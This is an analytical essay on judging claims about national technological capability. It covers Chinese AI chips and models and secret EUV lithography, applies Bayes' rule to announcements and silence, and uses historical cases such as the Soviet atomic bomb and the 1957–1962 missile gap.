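Training has two main phases. In pre-training, which needs by far the most computing, a model learns patterns from trillions of tokens. In post-training, developers refine it with examples and feedback. Much of post-training consists of running the model repeatedly, which Chinese chips handle comparatively well. A company that did only the post-training on Huawei chips can truthfully say it used them "in training".

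Huawei announced that its chips supported DeepSeek's V4 model, and Reuters later reported that they had done some of the training, but Huawei did not say which phase. In a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei processors. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that this many could serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the post-training, but they found no proof that Huawei chips did the pre-training. In June 2026, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips.

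Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, made a bolder claim the same month. It said that it had trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked the arithmetic. LongCat activates only about 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan reported 35 trillion tokens of training data. A standard approximation multiplies the two and then multiplies by six:

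6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ calculations

Older Huawei chips could do this in about 1.7 million chip-days, or roughly a month on 50,000 chips. Meituan also complained that its chips had less memory than an H800. That rules out Huawei's newer processors and fits the older 910B. The claim is therefore feasible and internally consistent, although no outsider has confirmed it. LongCat performs at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

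By December state media had more examples. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), a Global Times article, cites media reports that China Telecom did all the training for Xing4.1-Preview, including pre-training, on 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. China Telecom had livestreamed the system at work for three days. A livestream is better evidence than a press release, but it shows only that the chips are running, not which model they are training. Xing activates about 17 billion parameters per token, roughly a third as many as LongCat.

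These cases make it likely that Chinese companies can pre-train sizeable models on Chinese chips, but they don't show that the best Chinese models are trained on them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham say DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs. They estimate that 50,000 of Huawei's newest processors would need about 49 days for a run the size of Kimi K3's, while the same number of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory finish in five.

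Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips to develop K3 in breach of export controls. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) reports that the firms involved had not responded publicly by late July. If he is right, K3's scores are not evidence that Chinese chips are capable. The accusation also works slightly against Washington's interests, since by making it he concedes that the controls leaked.

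A model's weights can't settle disputes about which chips trained it, but its design sometimes gives a clue. DeepSeek had a motive to hide any use of the banned H100 when it said that it had trained V3 on H800s, a version with slower links between chips. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of DeepSeek's methods make most sense for a developer limited by slow links. That is good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, but it doesn't show that it used only H800s.

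### Admissions of weakness

On December 6, 2026, Yan Junjie, the founder of the Shanghai company MiniMax, gave his new model, M4, 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. An admission like this deserves more weight than a boast because it goes against the speaker's interest. A founder at a launch wants to impress customers and investors, so he has reason to hide a chip shortage and little to gain from inventing one. The Global Times, which reported the remarks, also had little reason to print them unless Yan had made them.

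Yan benefited from his admission, however. He went on to claim a 55-fold gain in efficiency within two months, which sounds more impressive from a company short of chips, and promised a stronger version soon. An admission can also be a request to Beijing for money or for permission to import. Analysts should give most weight to admissions that the speaker did not expect outsiders to hear. Liang told his investors in private that 16,000 Huawei processors were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find that ratio of four to one reasonable for running models, but generous to Huawei for training the largest, where they put it at eight or ten to one.

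### How independent is the progress?

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on "capabilities extracted from American models". The usual method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reported the same month that an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

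Outsiders cannot easily check the distillation accusation, because the best evidence is in the usage records of American companies that compete with the accused. The committee also wants Washington to back an American open-weight alternative, and the finding helps its case. But distillation cannot explain everything. American researchers have reproduced some of the results in DeepSeek's V3 and R1 papers, and CSIS concludes that the innovations are real. A model that learned from American models' answers still has whatever ability CAISI measures. The independence claim matters instead for judging whether China would keep pace if American companies managed to cut off access.

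### Models that nobody releases

All of these lags compare models that outsiders can test. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is a rare exception because it includes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. On the browser-hacking test, Mythos scored 57 percent, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. On PortBench, a programming test, it beat GPT-5.5 by only two points. A lag based on generally available models would therefore have understated the American lead in hacking, but barely in programming. Sacks claimed in July that the gap is even larger when you count what the laboratories keep to themselves. He may be right, but he offered no evidence that a Chinese reader could test.

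Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also judged that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

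Readers of the published assessment therefore have to take METR's word for its main conclusion, even though the company cooperated. A government with a secret laboratory would have a stronger motive to withhold evidence, because evidence of how fast its research is moving also tends to show a rival how to speed up. A rival could still learn something if an inspector saw everything and published only a conclusion, but both governments would first have to trust the same inspector.

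METR's estimate also affects how to interpret a lag measured in months. If American models improve twice as fast as before, a Chinese model six months behind is twice as far behind in ability as it used to be, so a steady lag in months hides a widening gap. Outsiders can't correct for this while the newest models stay inside the laboratories. When a developer releases one, the release date sets only the latest possible date for when the developer reached that ability, which may have been months earlier.

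## Estimate how likely the claim is to be true, and what silence means

Evidence about a claim arrives in pieces. A teardown may come months after an announcement, and an official may have to make a decision before then. Bayes' rule shows how much each piece should change the estimated probability that the claim is true. It also applies when nobody announces anything, but silence is harder to interpret because some governments stay silent to hide a failure and others to hide a success.

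### A worked case

The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 20 percent means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a ministry announces that a domestic factory is selling 5 nm chips. Before the announcement, an analyst thought there was a 20 percent chance that such a factory existed. She thinks there was a 60 percent chance the ministry would announce this if the factory existed and a 30 percent chance if it didn't, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, which is a probability of 33 percent. She should take the claim more seriously, but it is still probably false.

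A laboratory then buys one of the chips and finds circuits of the right dimensions. If that result is 20 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 1-to-2 to 10-to-1, or 91 percent. The remaining 9 percent allows for laboratory mistakes and for tricks like the relabelled Motorola chips in the Hanxin fraud.

If the ministry says nothing, the estimate falls from 20 percent to 12.5 percent. On the same figures, the probability of silence is 40 percent if the factory exists and 70 percent if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 40/70, or about 0.57.

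These inputs are illustrative. The table changes one at a time and gives the resulting probability, in percent, that the factory exists:

| Input changed | After the announcement | After announcement and teardown | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 91 | 12.5 |
| Starting estimate 10%, not 20% | 18 | 82 | 6 |
| Starting estimate 40% | 57 | 96 | 28 |
| False announcement 15% likely, not 30% | 50 | 95 | 11 |
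| False announcement 60% likely | 20 | 83 | 20 |
| Teardown ratio 5, not 20 | 33 | 71 | 12.5 |

Physical evidence matters most. Even if the ministry would announce a nonexistent factory as readily as a real one, a teardown with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises an estimate of 20 percent to 83 percent. Until someone has a chip to open, the result depends mostly on the starting estimate, so two analysts who began at 10 and 40 percent will still be far apart after hearing the same announcement.

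Analysts can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent. An analyst who starts at 20 percent and treats four reports of the ministry's announcement as independent evidence, each with a ratio of 2, will reach 80 percent instead of 33.

### Where the announcement probabilities come from

An analyst can start from past cases. Suppose she has a file of ten projects that worked, six of which their sponsors announced, and twenty that failed, six of which their sponsors still presented as successes. She would estimate that sponsors announce 60 percent of successes and falsely claim success for 30 percent of failures. Real files are short and biased. They omit successes that stayed secret and failures that nobody advertised, so both percentages come out too high.

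She should then adjust for the speaker. A start-up competing for a city grant might announce success 80 percent of the time if its chip works and 70 percent if it doesn't, so the ratio is barely more than 1. A company that sells phones to the public would be found out within weeks, so its false announcements should be rarer and its ratio higher. It helps to write down both percentages before reading the news, because a reader who already likes or distrusts the speaker will be tempted to choose numbers that fit that opinion.

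For an announcement, only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so figures of 90 and 45 percent would also have raised the estimate to 33 percent. For silence, their size matters too. At 90 and 45 percent, silence would have cut the estimate to 4 percent instead of 12.5, because when a government nearly always announces real successes, its silence is strong evidence that it hasn't succeeded. The main thing to estimate about a silent government is therefore how likely it would have been to announce a success.

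### Why silence should betray weakness

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that silence almost always means bad news when the speaker could prove its claims. Suppose four chipmakers have yields of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, and each can publish an audited figure at no cost. Buyers at first assume that a chipmaker that publishes nothing has the average yield, 50 percent. The two best chipmakers then publish because their yields are higher. The average of the remaining two is 30 percent, so the chipmaker with 40 percent publishes too. Only the worst stays silent, so buyers can infer that its yield is 20 percent.

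The argument fails if publishing helps a rival. Suppose publishing a figure would hurt the 60 percent chipmaker as much as losing 10 points of yield. It would hurt the best chipmaker as much as losing 60 points, because foreign governments would rush to cut off its supplies. The 60 percent chipmaker still publishes, but the best one stays silent, as do the two worst. Buyers who take silence as a sign of a bad factory then badly misjudge the best one.

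The argument also holds only if the audience knows there is something to disclose and it can be proved without giving the secret away. Military secrets often meet neither condition.

### When a strong state stays quiet

Only some weapons work just as well after a rival learns about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully in the 1960s and kept quiet about it, for fear that Moscow would make them harder to find. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability.

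Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they have substitutes for it and expect the rival to respond slowly or weakly. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, Washington released intercepted radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. It had other ways to listen, and changing the Soviet air defence force's procedures would have been slow and expensive. By contrast, East German intelligence sources described an American programme of the early 1980s for jamming Soviet command systems. Moscow could have fixed the weakness cheaply, and Washington said nothing about the programme.

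Green and Long were answering scholars who thought states had little reason to reveal secret capabilities. They argue that in a long peacetime rivalry, the political gains from looking strong can outweigh the military advantage lost by revealing a capability. Their main evidence is one detailed history of American antisubmarine warfare, so applying the theory to Chinese chipmaking is an extrapolation. A report by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, discusses another motive for revealing a capability, which is to induce a rival to spend money on countermeasures. By the same reasoning, a false disclosure might have the same effect.

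A strong state may even act weak. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) gives the example of China in the Korean War. In autumn 1950 China warned American forces not to advance into North Korea, but it did not visibly mobilise or prepare Beijing for air raids, so Washington concluded that the threats were empty. In late November American commanders still estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. But more than 300,000 Chinese soldiers had crossed the border, marching at night and staying still by day whenever aircraft appeared. They defeated the offensive that General MacArthur launched on November 24.

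In Slantchev's model, a state makes a demand, and a rival who rejects it must decide whether to arm further before they fight. Suppose arming would raise the rival's chance of winning by 5 points against a weak state and 25 against a strong one, at a cost equivalent to 10 points. The rival should then arm only if it sees more than a 25 percent chance that the state is strong. A strong state that proves its strength may win concessions, but if it fails to win them, it will face a better-armed rival, so it sometimes does better by making the modest demand of a weak state. Slantchev concludes that a missing signal does not prove weakness, and that democracies may be at a disadvantage because they find their resolve hard to hide.

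For technology, the equivalent of the rival's extra arming is tighter export controls. In the worked case, an announcement raised the rival's estimate to 33 percent, and silence lowered it to 12.5 percent. If the rival tightens controls when its estimate is above 25 percent, a state with a real but vulnerable factory has a good reason to keep quiet.

Suppose the state would announce a real success only 10 percent of the time but, if it had not succeeded, would falsely claim success 30 percent of the time to impress or mislead. Silence then raises the estimated chance of success from 20 to 24 percent, and an announcement lowers it to 8 percent.

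Silence is most informative when it breaks a habit of publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission. He reasoned that the Americans must be building a bomb and wrote to Stalin. But such a break can also hide weakness, as when SMIC stopped reporting its revenue from 14 nm chips because it was selling so few.

### The machine in Shenzhen

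The EUV prototype in Shenzhen had nearly every feature that makes concealment sensible. According to Reuters, a team completed it in early 2025, and it nearly fills a factory floor. The team included recently retired, Chinese-born engineers from ASML, who had reverse-engineered the company's machines. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and recognised former colleagues inside who were also using aliases. Managers told staff that nobody outside could know what they were building or that they were there. Huawei, which coordinates much of the work, keeps its own teams apart so that few employees know the project's scope.

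Foreign governments could have disrupted the project if they had known the details. The builders salvaged components from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. They also used restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. An official announcement would have shown Washington, The Hague and Tokyo what to block, and China had no other source of EUV machines. By Green and Long's reasoning, this capability was worth hiding. Langdao Silex, the Shanghai start-up with the EUV light source, says 90 percent of its components are Chinese, so publicity puts it at less risk. It also needs investors, which may be the simpler explanation for its openness.

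Despite the secrecy, some signs of the project were public. The Shanghai team of Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. In March 2025 an optics institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. These were strong evidence that China was trying hard to build such a machine, but much weaker evidence that it had one, since a struggling team would also file patents and hire. In April 2025, when the prototype was already running, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to build an EUV machine.

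The December 2025 Reuters account relies on anonymous sources, two of whom supplied most of the technical details. They said the government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. No Chinese official has announced either date, and the authorities did not answer Reuters' questions. By April 2026, The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* was describing an ambition to begin mass production by 2028, a much harder goal. A single working chip in 2028 would meet only the target Reuters reported.

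The sceptics mostly accept that the machine exists. Van Gerven (2025), in *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, objected on the day the story spread that hundreds of laboratories could generate EUV light if they tried. He noted that Reuters gave no details on the masks, the stages that move the wafer, or the instruments that measure the result. Ahn Jin-ho, the EUV specialist in Seoul, told The Korea Herald (reprinted in The Star) that a one-off demonstration was possible but a machine for high-volume manufacturing was unlikely within the next decade. He pointed out that Nikon and Canon once dominated lithography but never mastered EUV. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work for ASML, was more hopeful. He told Reuters that the task was feasible and that China had the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV worked.

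The same evidence can have very different likelihood ratios for different claims. A machine that generates EUV light is excellent evidence that China has built a light source and some of the optics around it. It is only modest evidence that China will be making chips with EUV by 2030, because a project that later stalls on mirrors would probably pass this milestone too. ASML took 18 years to get from its prototype to commercial chips, and at that pace the Shenzhen team would get there in 2043. A team that can dismantle finished machines should be faster, but no past case shows by how much.

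The wait continued through 2026. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still listed China's EUV machine as a prototype that had produced no chips, and put Chinese production of the older DUV machines at five a year, against 130 for ASML. In October, Jo found experts still doubtful that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. The news that month concerned Langdao Silex, whose light source produced 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), while ASML's production machines use several hundred. Langdao Silex's project in Shanghai is easy to confuse with the one in Shenzhen, but its low power is little evidence about the Shenzhen machine.

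No one appears to have reported a chip from Shenzhen by early December 2026. That should lower estimates only slightly, because even the optimistic target was two years away and the builders would probably hide a success. Continued silence in 2031 should lower them more, since working chips would by then have to go into products that outsiders can open.

### The Soviet bomb, 1947 to 1949

Two years before the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, its foreign minister hinted that it had one. In a Moscow speech on November 6, 1947, Vyacheslav Molotov mocked Americans who trusted in the secret of the bomb, "even though it has long since ceased to be a secret". Time's *To Shake in Our Shoes* reported that American editors gave the remark headlines fit for a catastrophe. Time thought Molotov was speaking to a domestic audience and had said no more than American scientists had been saying for two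 years.

Time read Molotov's words correctly. Soviet spies had supplied a description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, so he could truthfully say that the secret was out. But the Soviet reactor that would make the plutonium did not start until June 1948. Molotov could have made the same remark with or without a bomb, so it should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of whether the Soviets had one.

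American preparations did not depend on Molotov. In September 1947 General Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, had ordered the air force to set up a system for detecting foreign nuclear explosions, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. American estimates of when one would occur were poor. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's top-secret *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project*, dated July 1, 1949, gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely.

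The Soviet Union tested its bomb on August 29, 1949, and announced nothing. On September 3 an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive particles. Further flights collected more samples, which were analysed by Tracerlab, a private laboratory, and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. If an official had thought there was a 5 percent chance of a Soviet bomb in 1949, and the particles were a thousand times as likely to be found after a test as without one, he should have raised his estimate to about 98 percent.

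Before September 1949, clean air samples were evidence that the Soviet Union had not tested a bomb. If a network would detect nine tests in ten, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and would lower an estimated probability of a test from 20 percent to about 2 percent. Moscow's silence over the same months was much weaker evidence, because Stalin had good reason to hide a first bomb before he had a second.

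President Truman announced the news on September 23. In *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Truman (1949) said only that there was evidence that "an atomic explosion" had occurred, and did not claim to know how many bombs Moscow had. According to History News Network, the White House wanted to forestall Soviet boasting, and the announcement evidently shocked Moscow, which had not known that the Americans could detect a test. Truman had therefore revealed a secret American capability. His choice to reveal it fits Green and Long's theory fairly well, since Moscow had no easy way to keep radioactive debris out of the air.

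Two days later the Soviet news agency TASS replied without confirming the test, suggesting that the explosion might have been blasting for dams, mines and canals. *RUSSIA AND THE ATOMIC BOMB*, a newspaper report from London, says TASS claimed that the country had possessed the *secret* of the bomb since 1947. According to *HOW LONG HAS SOVIET HAD ATOM BOMB?*, a report from Washington, TASS claimed that the country "had this weapon at its disposal" in 1947. Only the claim about the secret was true. Sources in Berlin gave another date, quoting a Soviet adviser as saying that the experiments had reached a decisive stage in January 1949.

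Officials in Washington immediately suspected that the Soviet claim to have had the bomb since 1947 was propaganda. A CIA summary of reactions found that the few commentators who discussed the claim rejected it. Their doubt was reasonable because a state that had had the bomb for two years would probably have tested it, and the detection network had found no earlier test. American experts correctly dismissed this false claim within days of learning that they had underestimated the Soviet programme by one to four years. A decade later, they overestimated Soviet missiles.

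### Announcing that a secret exists

A speaker can also disclose that it has found something without saying what it is. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long, Holmes (2020) recommends that military leaders reveal what a weapon can do but hide the technical data. Green and Long had warned that a rival may not believe an assertion made without proof.

The American government and two AI companies tried a version of this in December 2026. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in current use. It named neither the companies nor the algorithms, according to *NSA calls for immediate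 encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, claimed much more than the agency had said.

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies withheld their methods, the exact timing of the discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms. Since the new standards are unaffected, the weaknesses are most likely in the older public-key algorithms they are meant to replace, such as RSA. Readers cannot infer how much computing an attack would need.

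The statement describes two discoveries but is one piece of evidence, because the companies wrote it together and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. The companies' plans for their own systems are better evidence, since both are bringing forward their move to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. They would have had to do this work eventually, but doing it early is a lot of effort to support a false claim. The NSA, which employs expert cryptographers and had received the companies' reports, also issued a warning under its own name. The weaknesses therefore very likely exist, but their severity is much less certain.

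In this case the audience believed too much. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. Rumours were already circulating that AI was about to solve P versus NP, an open problem that bears on encryption. That Monday, Anthropic had also published a theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. According to the joint statement, this work is unrelated to the new weaknesses, but readers who had seen both stories could easily have connected the two.

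Disclosure also had a downside for the government, because foreign targets can now replace their encryption too. An agency that wanted to exploit the weaknesses against those targets would have preferred silence. Washington may have disclosed the weaknesses because it values protecting its own networks more, or because it expects others to find them soon. The companies hint at the second reason by noting that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

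Even this limited disclosure helps a rival, who now knows that the weaknesses exist and that AI models can find them. Similarly, Soviet physicists learned from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, so the effort of building one would not be wasted.

Without learning the secret, outsiders can check whether the two companies finish replacing their encryption by mid-2027, as they promised in the statement. If they do, that will support their account of how serious the findings are. If they miss the deadline without explanation, analysts should lower their estimate of the danger.

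## Recognise a bluff: the Soviet missile claims of 1957 to 1962

The first Soviet atomic bomb came earlier than American intelligence had expected, but a decade later American intelligence made the opposite mistake and expected Soviet missiles too soon. This time Soviet leaders had encouraged the mistake. From 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev spoke as if his country had a large and growing force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap", but in mid-1961 the Soviet Union had only four ICBM launchers.

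### From a true claim to a false one

The claims began with real achievements. On August 26, 1957, the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test. Bird and Bird report in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA volume on the episode, that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed the launch site in Kazakhstan three weeks earlier. On October 4, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and anyone with a suitable radio could hear it pass overhead.

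Khrushchev then moved from testing to production. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959), by the American office that monitored foreign media, lists his public statements on the subject. These are the main ones:

| Date | Claim, in the official English version |
|---|---|
| November 22, 1957 | The USSR was "the first to produce an ICBM" |
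| November 14, 1958 | Production "has been successfully set up" |
| January 27, 1959 | "Serial production" has been organised |
| February 5, 1959 | It is "not an idle boast" that "volume production" has been organised |
| February 13, 1959 | "Volume production" has started; the Russian verb means "mastered" |

Khrushchev used the same Russian adjective, *seriinoye*, in all three speeches of 1959. Soviet translators first rendered it as "serial" and then as "volume", and by November an American intelligence estimate was quoting the February 5 speech as a claim of "mass production". A Soviet professor visiting the United States had told reporters that serial production was a stage between prototypes and mass production, but Soviet media never carried his remark.

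The claim of February 5 may have been narrowly true, since the Soviet Union had test-fired 25 ICBMs by that August and some factory must have been making them. But Khrushchev went on to misleadingly imply a much larger force. He bragged that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. In November 1959 he said that the country had "stockpiled so many rockets" and warheads that it could wipe any attacker from the face of the earth.

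In the same speech he said that a single factory had turned out 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in one year, but he never gave the size of the ICBM force. Mihalka (1982), in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, quotes his answer to Americans who thought the number was small: it is better to count the money in your own pocket than in the other fellow's. He also treated Western belief as proof, telling an audience at a factory in Ryazan that Western leaders had doubted the claim at first, then decided it must be true because the Russians had said it.

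### How the CIA read the words

Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA branch responsible for Soviet missile production, asked the broadcast analysts in early 1959 to study the claims. They noticed the change of translation and found that TASS had edited a speech by Dmitri Ustinov, a senior official, to remove a reference to "various types of ICBMs" in serial production. They also recorded that no other member of the Presidium, the ruling committee, had spoken publicly about ICBM production. But they treated Khrushchev's changing verbs as possible signs of progress in the factories, and did not discuss whether his wording had changed without any such progress.

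In June 1959 Inlow and Edward Proctor, a CIA economist, wrote a paper assessing this work. They accepted as fact that mass production had begun, although Inlow's own branch had found little new evidence that winter. A CIA study (1960) searched Khrushchev's statements on war for their underlying assumptions and found growing confidence in Soviet strength. That method works only if the speaker believes what he says. American intelligence knew that he might not, since the CIA had produced *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957) three months before the missile test.

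Khrushchev's claims also fitted a number analysts already expected. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, American attachés had counted 28 Bison bombers, and Air Force intelligence assumed about twice as many existed. The official estimate soon projected 500 long-range bombers, roughly what the Soviets would need to destroy the targets analysts thought they wanted to hit. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* traces the error to a Soviet deception at the display. Some people think the same aircraft flew past more than once, but nobody has confirmed it.

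Proctor's team corrected the bomber estimate by studying photographs of tail numbers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none in between, so the factory was building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, whose account Bird and Bird reprint, Air Force intelligence then moved the figure of 500 from bombers to missiles after Sputnik. The November 1957 estimate was that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed.

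By the time the United States completed its main estimate for 1959, known as NIE 11-8-59, the projections had come down, but they were still far too high. This table compares them with the number of launchers that later analysis established:

| Middle of | Intelligence community | Air Force | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
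| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

The projection for 1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, and the projection for 1963 was four to five times too high. The error shrank because the Soviets deployed a better missile they had been developing. The Arms Control Association puts the number of missiles deployed at the end of 1960 at two, which would make the early estimates even less accurate.

### Clues that pointed the other way

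American radar and listening posts could follow Soviet missile tests. A panel of outside experts led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had counted ten ICBM tests by November 1958 and expected 20 to 30 more by July 1959. When it met again in late August, there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace and would produce about ten missiles in the near term. But it changed only the schedule and did not question the goal, still expecting up to 400 or 500 missiles by late 1962.

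Thomas Lanphier had noticed the contradiction a year before. He worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas missile and needed at least 20 tests before it could call a missile ready. In August 1958 the CIA told him it had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. He reasoned that either this count or the projection of hundreds of missiles must be wrong, and decided that the CIA was missing tests. An investigation found no evidence that it was. His sources had probably counted shorter-range missiles, which the same radar in Turkey could detect.

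The search for bases was even less productive. In early 1960 analysts reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations, many of them from a closely held Air Force list. They confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. They rated four others as possible and none as probable, left 12 undetermined, and classed the rest as doubtful or negative.

Inlow also compared the supposed Soviet programme with the American one. He estimated that deploying 500 missiles on the projected dates would take up to half a million construction workers and many factories. Analysts should have been finding signs of such an effort all over the country.

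### "We have not looked everywhere"

Those who believed the Soviets had a large missile force pointed out that the U-2 had not photographed much of the Soviet Union, and that President Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy. Both points were true, and the U-2 had not yet reached Plesetsk in northern Russia, where the Soviets deployed their first ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6. Francis Gary Powers was due to photograph Plesetsk on May 1, 1960, but Soviet forces shot him down, which ended the overflights.

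But the argument is much weaker for a big force than for a small one. Suppose the U-2 had photographed a quarter of the places where a missile base could stand. It would have had a 75 percent chance of missing a single base. The chance of missing all of ten bases scattered at random would have been 0.75¹⁰, or under 6 percent. By Bayes' rule, an analyst who had given even odds to a ten-base force should have cut the probability to about 5 percent after the flights found nothing. For a single base, the probability should have fallen only to 43 percent.

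The Soviets could have built bases where the aircraft didn't fly, which would have made the search less informative. But analysts expected the missiles to travel by rail and the bases to be near the tracks, which limited the likely sites.

Some officers went further and treated the lack of evidence as a sign that the missiles were well hidden, a theory that photographs could not disprove. The intelligence staff of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, gave briefings on missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, helped their case by boasting that launch positions were easy to conceal.

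### Who gained from high estimates

A large Soviet force justified a large American one, which meant more money for the Air Force and a bigger market for Convair. Lanphier took his complaint to Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who was preparing to run for president. Democrats used the gap to argue that Eisenhower, a Republican, was neglecting the country's defence.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in his 1958 Senate race and again in the 1960 presidential race. In October 1960 he said on television that the Soviets would be "ahead of us in those very decisive weapons of war". The Arms Control Association reports that he preferred the Air Force's figures to what administration officials told him. His claim had some support in the evidence of the time. In late 1957 the United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles ready by 1961, so even the official estimate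 of 140 to 200 Soviet missiles gave the Soviets a lead of at least two to one. Eisenhower doubted the gap, but he could not explain why without revealing the U-2.

In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that estimates would now be based on what the Soviets would probably build instead of what they could build. The new method was better, but it looked like a political trick. Senator Lyndon Johnson, who also wanted the presidency, demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed.

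The Army and Navy also had a motive, since they competed with the Air Force for money. They made the lowest estimates, projecting 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961 and 200 by mid-1963. Colleagues discounted these figures, partly because of the rivalry and partly because the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe in the Soviet atomic bomb. But the Army and Navy estimates were the closest to the truth. An analyst who discards a figure because its source benefits from it will sometimes discard the best one.

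Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, could not see the disagreement because the CIA stopped sharing its estimates with contractors after 1958. They knew that the figure of 500 was uncertain, so they also tested their conclusions against attacks with only 250 or 150 missiles. They thought this allowed generously for error, but the true number was far below 150.

### How the Americans found out

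On October 24, 1960, a missile exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet rocket forces, along with many others. Moscow Radio said that Nedelin had died in an air crash. American analysts worked out what had happened from unusual flights into the area and from secret informants, and learned that the missile was a new type. The existing SS-6 was reliable enough to launch spacecraft but made a poor weapon, because its extremely cold fuel could not stay in the tanks for long and each base needed vast amounts of equipment. The Soviets had built only a few launchers for it and were waiting for its successor.

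Satellites photographed most of the areas that earlier searches had missed. In August 1960 the first Corona satellite to return film produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The mission that December photographed an ICBM site, and by the summer of 1961 analysts could see that many suspected bases were either not bases or still under construction.

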